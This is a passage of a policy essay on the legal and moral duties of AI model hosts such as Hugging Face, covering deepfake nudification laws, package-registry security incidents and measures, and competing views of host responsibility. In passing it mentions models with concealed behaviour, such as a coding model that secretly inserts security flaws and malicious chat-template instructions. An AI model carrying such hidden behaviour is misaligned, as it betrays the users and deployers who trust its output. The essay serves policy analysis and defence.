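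The Act covers websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and it lists messages, videos, images, games and audio files as examples. Models are not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, so Hugging Face may well be covered.

Even so, the duty covers images, not the tools that make them. If a publisher posts a fake nude picture of an actress as a sample on a model's page, she can have the picture removed within 48 hours, but the Act gives her no right to have the model removed. The Act also does little about a Space that shows a picture only to the visitor who requested it, because the platform has published nothing that she could find and report.

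State laws come closer to the tools:

- California's AB 621, in force since January 1, 2026, lets victims sue people who knowingly help to make sexual deepfakes. It presumes that a company is knowingly helping if the company keeps supplying a deepfake pornography service for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does.
- California's AB 853 will apply to sites that offer the weights or source code of generative AI systems for download, starting January 1, 2027. They may not knowingly offer a system that fails to put the required marks of AI origin in its output.
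- Minnesota also has a law against nudification tools, the one that Masnick criticises for its broad definition of intimate parts.

AB 853 is unusual because it explicitly regulates model hosting, but it deals with labelling, and a correctly labelled fake still harms the person it depicts. AB 621 could affect a host that rents machines to an obvious nudifier, but it would probably not cover a general photo editor. A host might also argue that either law conflicts with Section 230, which overrides inconsistent state laws.

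### UK offences for tools that make abuse images

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deals with the tools more directly, by making it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a generator of fake intimate images. The offence has been in force since June 29, 2026, and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The generator can be a program, electronic information or a service, so both a downloadable model and a Space can qualify. The offence applies to companies as well as individuals.

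Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the publisher supplied the thing for making such images. They do not have to prove what the publisher privately intended. Hanson and Levitt (2026), the ministers who introduced the clause, explained the test in the same terms. Renaming a celebrity model "Test model" would therefore be a weak defence if an archive site sent users to it under the celebrity's name.

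The test may be more lenient toward general-purpose editors. Many reasonable people would think that a tool for restoring old photographs is meant for that, even if it can also make a clothed person appear nude. The EU's ban could still apply to such a tool, because the ban covers foreseeable results as well as intended ones.

A host that stores a user's generator commits no offence if it did not know what the upload was and removed it promptly after finding out. This is close to the EU's rule, except that a host that knowingly leaves the upload in place may face a criminal penalty.

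However, the exception is for "storing information", and it might not protect a host that runs a Space, because the host might also be supplying a service. The host would then need another defence, which requires it to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without consent. Those steps have to come before the misuse, so the duty would in effect start before any report. On October 15, the Home Office published police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), but only courts can decide how far the storage exception extends.

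The same Act contains a separate offence for child sexual abuse image generators. It also covers possession and, according to the UK government, carries a maximum sentence of five years. Hosts have the same exception for uploads they did not know about. This offence was not yet in force in England and Wales on July 28, 2026.

Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes a new 48-hour removal duty for images, much like the American one. It also notes that the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover some chatbots that talk only to their own user. Ministers now have the power to extend the Act to AI services but are not required to do so. Malicious files fall under older law, the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002, which protect a host from liability if it does not know that a file is illegal, or if it acts quickly once it knows.

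### The White House commitments and Nvidia

Nvidia is one of six companies that accepted voluntary commitments from the White House in 2026. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The government's minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

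These measures concern how a company controls its own AI work. The reported terms do not require Nvidia to examine models that others upload to a site it owns. Hugging Face is not one of the six companies, and Nvidia's purchase of it had not closed by December 4. If the deal closes in 2027 as planned, an auditor could choose to look at the hub as part of Nvidia's business. But the commitments are voluntary and would not give a victim the right to have a model removed.

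### Three cases

The table shows how these laws apply to a host that did not make the upload. "After knowledge" means the duty starts when the host learns what the upload is.

| Case | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports a malicious file | After knowledge: remove it quickly or risk losing immunity | After knowledge: remove it quickly or risk losing immunity | No general duty to remove it, and Section 230 blocks most lawsuits |
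| A hub offers a nudification model for download | After knowledge, if the model is illegal; the ban may not cover weights alone | After knowledge: remove it promptly or risk prosecution | No federal duty to remove the model, but sample images must go within 48 hours of a valid request |
| A Space runs a nudification model | After knowledge; earlier if the host counts as the provider | After knowledge if the exception for storage applies; otherwise earlier, through reasonable steps to prevent misuse | Unsettled under Section 230; in California, a 30-day limit after receiving evidence about a deepfake pornography service |

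In the first case, the host's duty ends when it removes the malicious file. None of these laws clearly requires an ordinary free hub to warn people who have already downloaded the file, even though their passwords may be at risk.

The table omits some hazards because hardly any rule applies to them. A language model without safeguards is generally legal to host in all three places, and no host has a general duty to test for concealed behaviour. Someone would have to discover and report the behaviour, and a host in the EU would have to act only if the report made clear that the model was illegal as well as dangerous.

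## Whether the lessons of package registries oblige model hosts

The law leaves hosts free to ignore many hazards, including some that package registries now guard against routinely. A host may still have a moral duty to do more than the law requires. One argument for such a duty starts from the registries' experience:

1. Model hubs share the features that exposed registries to attack: anyone can publish, users trust names, and software fetches files automatically.
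2. Some measures reduced attacks on registries at a tolerable cost.
3. Those measures also work for models.
4. Whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, and gains from the activity that causes it, ought to prevent it.

Therefore, model hosts ought to adopt these measures.

The argument depends heavily on its moral claim about easily preventable harm. The other claims show only that the measures would be useful, which is not enough to create a duty to adopt them.

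### The CISA and OpenSSF principles

*Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) lists the measures that a registry should consider. Cable and Steindler wrote the list for a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), in partnership with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

Each measure has a level. Level 1 covers basics, such as confirming users' email addresses and offering two-factor login. Level 2 includes scanning for malware and requiring two-factor login for the most important packages. At level 3, a registry requires two-factor login from every maintainer and publishes advisories that software can read. Cable and Steindler think every registry should work towards at least level 1, but they call level 3 "more aspirational", especially for small registries.

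CISA (2024) describes the levels as voluntary, and OpenSSF states that its working group creates no binding obligations. The list is good evidence of what people with registry experience recommend, but it does not establish whether a hub owes its users any of those measures.

### How similar the exposure is

In 2023, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* applied a risk analysis designed for package registries to Hugging Face. The comparison with registries suits some hubs better than others. In July 2024, Zhao and colleagues counted 752,269 models on Hugging Face but only 1,720 in the ONNX Model Zoo, few enough that its operators could look at every model themselves.

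A sceptic could reply that the worst registry attacks spread in a way that attacks on models do not. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on litellm, a Python package for calling language models. Attackers used a stolen token to release versions that collected passwords and files from users' computers. These versions had more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of litellm installs were fetching the latest version automatically. A bad release also reaches every project that depends on the package, whereas a retrained copy of a model stays the same when someone changes the original.

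This difference matters less than it appears to. According to PyPI, most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, often under misleading names, much like the fakes on Hugging Face. Hijacked packages such as litellm are the exception. The known attacks on hubs have also mostly come from new accounts, but a program that requests the "main" version of a popular model would automatically receive a hijacked update too.

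### Whether the measures reduced attacks

It is hard to show that the registries' measures reduced attacks overall. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 52 percent of its active users have phishing-resistant two-factor login and that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing. It also handled 66 percent of malware reports within 4 hours and 92 percent within 24 hours. These figures measure adoption and speed, but do not compare the number of successful attacks before and after a change. Large attacks continued in 2026.

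Even a before-and-after count could mislead, because attackers changed their methods over the same period. Evidence from individual attacks is more useful.

In July 2025, attackers emailed PyPI users a link to pypj.org, a lookalike site that relayed their logins to PyPI. This meant it could capture and use the codes from their phone apps as well as their passwords. The attackers got into four accounts and released two malicious versions of a package called num2words. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2025) explains that a security key would not have worked on the false address. According to EuroPython's *Anatomy of a Phishing Campaign* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, logins with such keys "stopped the attack cold". Neither source reports how many users a key protected, but the explanation of why keys work is convincing.

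Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested two other measures on 12 real incidents, in which attackers used stolen tokens or accounts to publish 41 malicious releases:

| Measure in the install tool | Malicious releases stopped | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore releases less than a day old | 36 of 41 | New versions arrive a day late |
| Refuse a release with weaker provenance than an earlier one | 17 of 41 | 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones fail to install |

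The waiting period worked well because the malicious releases stayed online for a median of only 3.1 hours. The provenance rule caught 17 out of 41, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding their own provenance. The rule also blocked legitimate software. Of the 16 failures among popular packages, 14 were caused by one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

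A waiting period works only if someone detects the malware in time. Thirteen users reported the bad litellm releases, and some had presumably installed them. If everyone waited a day, detection would depend more on scanners and researchers. Waiting also does not help against malware that nobody notices. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole cloud passwords and stayed up from March 2021 until November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

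Scanning also has drawbacks. *CHASE* cites a survey in which registry operators named false alarms as a major barrier to automatic scanners. The claim that registries found effective measures with tolerable drawbacks is therefore true of some measures, such as security keys and short waiting periods, but not of the provenance rule, at least when the rule blocks installation automatically.

### Which measures carry over to models

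Most of the main measures in the principles would help on a hub, though some need changes:

| Measure | Level | Would it work on a model hub? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login for publishers of the top 1% of packages | 3 | Yes, against account theft |
| No reuse of a deleted package's name and version | 2 | Only if the hub retires the whole name |
| Steps against typosquatting | 1 | In part, because honest derivatives also use famous names |
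| Easy ways for users to report malware | 2 | Yes |
| Scanning for known malware | 2 | For files, but not for a model's behaviour |
| Advisories that software can read | 3 | Yes, but they would miss undeclared derivatives |
| Signed provenance | 3 | For compressed copies and format conversions, but hardly for training |
| A public log of events on the site | 3 | Yes |

A model host that copied npm's ban on reuse word for word would not achieve the ban's purpose, because most programs that fetch models don't request an exact version. Those programs would stay exposed unless the host prevented anyone else from taking over a model's name.

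A public log would let outsiders notice suspicious changes, such as new files in a model that had been stable for years. It could also have shown that the name of the ARTEX agent's account changed between two malicious uploads.

The harder objection is that none of the measures in the principles involves judging what a package can do when it works as its author intended. They all deal with accounts, files, code or the registry's own systems. A hub could reach level 3 throughout and still offer a coding model that secretly inserts security flaws, or an image editor that undresses people in photos.

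The argument from package registries can therefore show that hosts ought to protect users from malicious files, stolen accounts and misleading names, but not that they ought to deal with harmful capabilities. That duty has to rest on the moral claim about easily prevented harm.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Legal scholars call the party that can avoid a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose that checking a file for malicious code takes ten minutes and 10,000 people download the file. If each of them checks it, they spend about 1,667 hours in total on work the host could do once in ten minutes. The result is the same for everyone, so there is little reason to repeat the check.

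Other checks depend on how someone uses the model. An ecologist with photographs of a particular forest can test whether DeepForest finds the tree crowns in them, but Hugging Face would have to guess which forests matter. So while the host can most easily prevent hazards that are the same for every user, the deployer is usually better placed to prevent those that depend on the setting.

Sometimes the developer can fix a problem most easily. *Deepfake Liability* (2026), an article in the *North Carolina Law Review*, proposes making manufacturers liable and discusses design defects and a duty of care. A developer who makes an image model less able to produce sexual images may prevent more harm than a host could with a filter. But some developers are anonymous, and others stopped maintaining their models years ago, so the host may be the only party anyone can still reach.

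A host has a duty to scan models only if something connects it to the harm, most likely its knowledge, control, benefit or capacity. It isn't enough that scanning is inexpensive, since a stranger with a fast computer could also scan Hugging Face at little expense but has no duty to do so.

### Knowledge, control, benefit and capacity

Hardly anyone thinks a host should keep distributing a file it knows steals passwords. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) praises Hugging Face for acting on such knowledge when it removed a harmful model, explained its decision and apologised.

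Bao Kham Chau and George He base a broader duty on an analogy with housing. The Berkman Klein Center's *Audio deepfakes and the regulation of the landlords of creativity* (2025) introduces their argument. The landlords are companies with the resources to build large generative models, and the tenants are users who rent access. A landlord who learns of a danger in a building has to deal with it. Chau and He argue that a company that learns of misuse against a private person must likewise make sure that nobody can produce the same content again.

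Chau and He also borrow the rule that a landlord can be liable for a danger it should have known about, so a host could not avoid its duty by never testing anything. They would make companies in the landlord's position liable by default. These companies could reduce their liability by limiting what unidentified users can do, or by keeping records that link each output to a user's request.

The landlord analogy fits some hosts better than others. Chau and He's main examples are OpenAI and Microsoft, which control both the models they rent out and access to them. Hugging Face can switch off a Space, but the model inside it usually belongs to someone else. The analogy is weakest for downloads, since a host cannot fix copies that users have already downloaded.

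Developers who release their models also have limited control. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which examines German law on child sexual abuse material, points out that someone who releases only a model cannot store users' requests or the resulting images. A host that runs the model has more control but may share it with others. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) notes that public model pages on Hugging Face included a box for trying out the model by default, and that it was unclear who was responsible for the output under the EU's AI Act. Morally, it matters that Hugging Face chose to turn the box on. It has even more control over its trending list, because it decides how the ranking works.

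Benefit is a better guide to who should pay for a safety measure than to who should carry it out. It is a natural ground for responsibility, since it seems unfair to keep the profits of an activity and leave the damage to others. But companies that build products on free Python packages may gain far more from PyPI than its operators do, and they still cannot quarantine a package, though they can pay the people who do.

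No one can be obliged to do what they are unable to do, but people outside the host can also help manage risk. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* proposes separating participation in risk management from ownership or control of AI systems, so that independent experts can contribute. AI Forensics contributed in this way when it tested Hugging Face's image-editing Spaces. It could report the results, but only their authors or Hugging Face could switch the Spaces off. Outside experts can make a host's duty easier to meet, but the host still has that duty.

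### A volunteer foundation and a $12.9 billion company

The nonprofit Python Software Foundation operates PyPI. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety employee, who works with a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters. Together they handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025.

Limited staffing can slow a response. A user reported the pypj.org emails to PyPI on a Saturday afternoon. Administrators, some of them volunteers, investigated and asked other companies to take down the fake site, but PyPI did not post a warning on its blog until Monday morning, 45 hours after the report.

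OpenSSF accepts that nonprofit registries have to balance security measures against limited resources. That seems right, since volunteers can't be obliged to give unlimited time. But a user whose passwords are stolen loses just as much when the host is a nonprofit, so users have the same claim to protection, and the companies that depend on the registry should help to meet it. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, already supports the positions of the two engineers who wrote PyPI's account of the litellm attack. A foundation can also explain which checks it does not perform, since this takes almost no resources.

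PyPI's record makes it difficult for a company to argue that it can't afford safety measures. With one full-time safety employee, PyPI enforces two-factor login for all publishers and can now quarantine a package automatically when trusted reporters flag it. Hugging Face, whose revenue Fortune (2026) put at roughly $150 million a year, can afford similar measures.

Hugging Face could even afford some human review. Giving every new repository five minutes would take almost 70 reviewers. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost about $7 million, or less than 5 percent of revenue. That would still hurt a company that Fortune describes as only nearing profitability, so it would be more reasonable to review new accounts and trending repositories first.

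Nvidia's purchase would give the hub an owner with far more money, engineers and computing power, although the $12.93 billion Nvidia has agreed to pay would go to the hub's current owners, not to safety work. Huang has presented better safety and model evaluation as possible benefits of the deal, so Nvidia could hardly argue later that it lacks the resources for such work.

Buying Hugging Face would also give Nvidia a conflict of interest, because Nvidia would publish its own models on the hub and decide which of its competitors' models to restrict. Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor. The more Nvidia polices the hub, the more publishers will need clear rules and a way to appeal to someone outside the company.

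### Hosts as infrastructure

People who see hosts as infrastructure compare them to a telephone network or a public road. In their view, the operator should keep the service running and act on reports of crime, while those who deploy a model must check that it is safe for their purpose.

There are good reasons for this view. A host doesn't know whether a model will sort holiday photographs or help diagnose patients, so a hospital that uses it has to test it anyway. Many useful tools can also do harm. Chau and He acknowledge this difficulty by citing a 1984 US Supreme Court case, in which the court held that Sony was not liable for customers' illegal copying because its video recorder had substantial lawful uses.

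Treating hosts as infrastructure also limits their power over speech. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis arguing that leading AI companies' content policies often fall short of international free-speech standards, including the requirement that a restriction be necessary. The analysis concerned generative AI companies' policies, but a hub's rules can affect every developer who publishes there. *Policy or Community?* (2026) argues that platforms often moderate models more to manage legal liability than to help creators act responsibly. A host that fears lawsuits may remove anything controversial.

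The comparison with a road fails where a host makes its own choices, such as ranking models by popularity or recommending ten of them to every visitor. Many deployers also can't check the models they use, including an ecologist whose software fetches a model without showing where it came from.

### Hosts as providers of security only

A second position is that hosts owe their users security but should not judge what models are able to do. Its main attraction is that a host can remove password stealers without taking sides in a political or moral dispute, because honest publishers and users nearly all want them gone. The registries' experience supports this position more directly than the others, because their measures are also limited to security.

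Security checks can also give users false assurance, however. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face's "Safe" label, which a company might take as a reason to skip its own tests. This risk is a good reason to use a narrower label, such as "no known malware found on December 4", but a weak argument against scanning, because users without a scan have less protection and may be just as trusting.

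Some hazards are also both security and capability problems. A malicious instruction in a chat template is clearly a security problem. The behaviour it causes is just as dangerous to the user when it is trained into the weights, but a host that refuses to judge what models do would never look for it.

### Duties to people outside the hub

On a third view, hosts owe care to everyone their service puts at risk, including people who never use it. Users can pick another hub, isolate a model or refuse to run it. A woman whose classmate uploads her photograph to an undressing tool can do none of these and may never learn that it happened. If being able to prevent harm with little effort creates a duty, the host's duty to her should be stronger than its duty to users, because she cannot protect herself.

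The strongest objection to this view is the risk of private censorship, since a host has to decide which harms justify a restriction. Narrow rules reduce this risk. For example, a host can ban tools for making sexual images of real people without also banning satire or models that produce offensive text. It can also give reasons for each removal and let publishers appeal.

Strict rules may also drive publishers to hosts with looser rules, as when users moved thousands of deepfake models from Civitai to Hugging Face. People with lawful reasons to use a banned model might follow the publishers to a site with weaker security. PyTorch Hub, for example, offers no protection when it runs code from repositories, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*.

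The risk that uploaders will move to another host is a poor objection to malware checks. An attacker who wants to steal passwords needs victims, and would leave most of them behind by moving to an obscure hub. The objection is stronger for deepfake models, because people who make deepfakes need only the tool, though some may not bother to follow it to another host.

### The three views applied

The views lead to different actions on a fake that steals passwords, a language model without safeguards and a Space that undresses people:

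| | Fake Privacy Filter | Safeguard-stripped model | Undressing Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Remove it after a report | Leave it up | Switch it off after a report |
| Security only | Check it before it can trend | Scan its files and leave it up | Check it only for threats to visitors |
| Care for third parties | Check it before it can trend | Restrict or remove it if its abilities are dangerous enough | Test it and require a filter |

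All three views support removing the fake Privacy Filter once Hugging Face knows what it does. They differ on Hugging Face's responsibility in the hours before anyone reported it. Hugging Face's own ranking had put the repository in front of users, and a short review would have exposed it. That makes a strong case for checking beforehand, even for someone who thinks hosts should otherwise stay neutral, though a strict supporter of the infrastructure view would say that users should have noticed the unfamiliar account name.

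The views are more evenly divided over a model stripped of its safeguards. Nobody objects to scanning its files for malware, and neither the infrastructure view nor the security view gives the host a reason to remove it. A duty to protect third parties doesn't automatically require removal either. A host that took this duty seriously would judge models by their abilities, so it might restrict an unaltered GLM-5.3 and leave a weak altered model alone. It would also have to weigh what defenders would lose if it restricted a model.

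A duty to act only on reports does little for victims of the undressing Space who never learn that the picture exists. Limiting the host's duty to security would be stranger, because Hugging Face would have to protect a visitor from malware while he used the Space to make a fake nude image of a classmate, but would have no duty to protect the classmate.

Care for third parties is the reason that best fits this case, because Hugging Face supplies the hardware and can test popular image editors automatically. For Spaces that its software cannot test, the company could review the most popular by hand and rely on reports for the rest.
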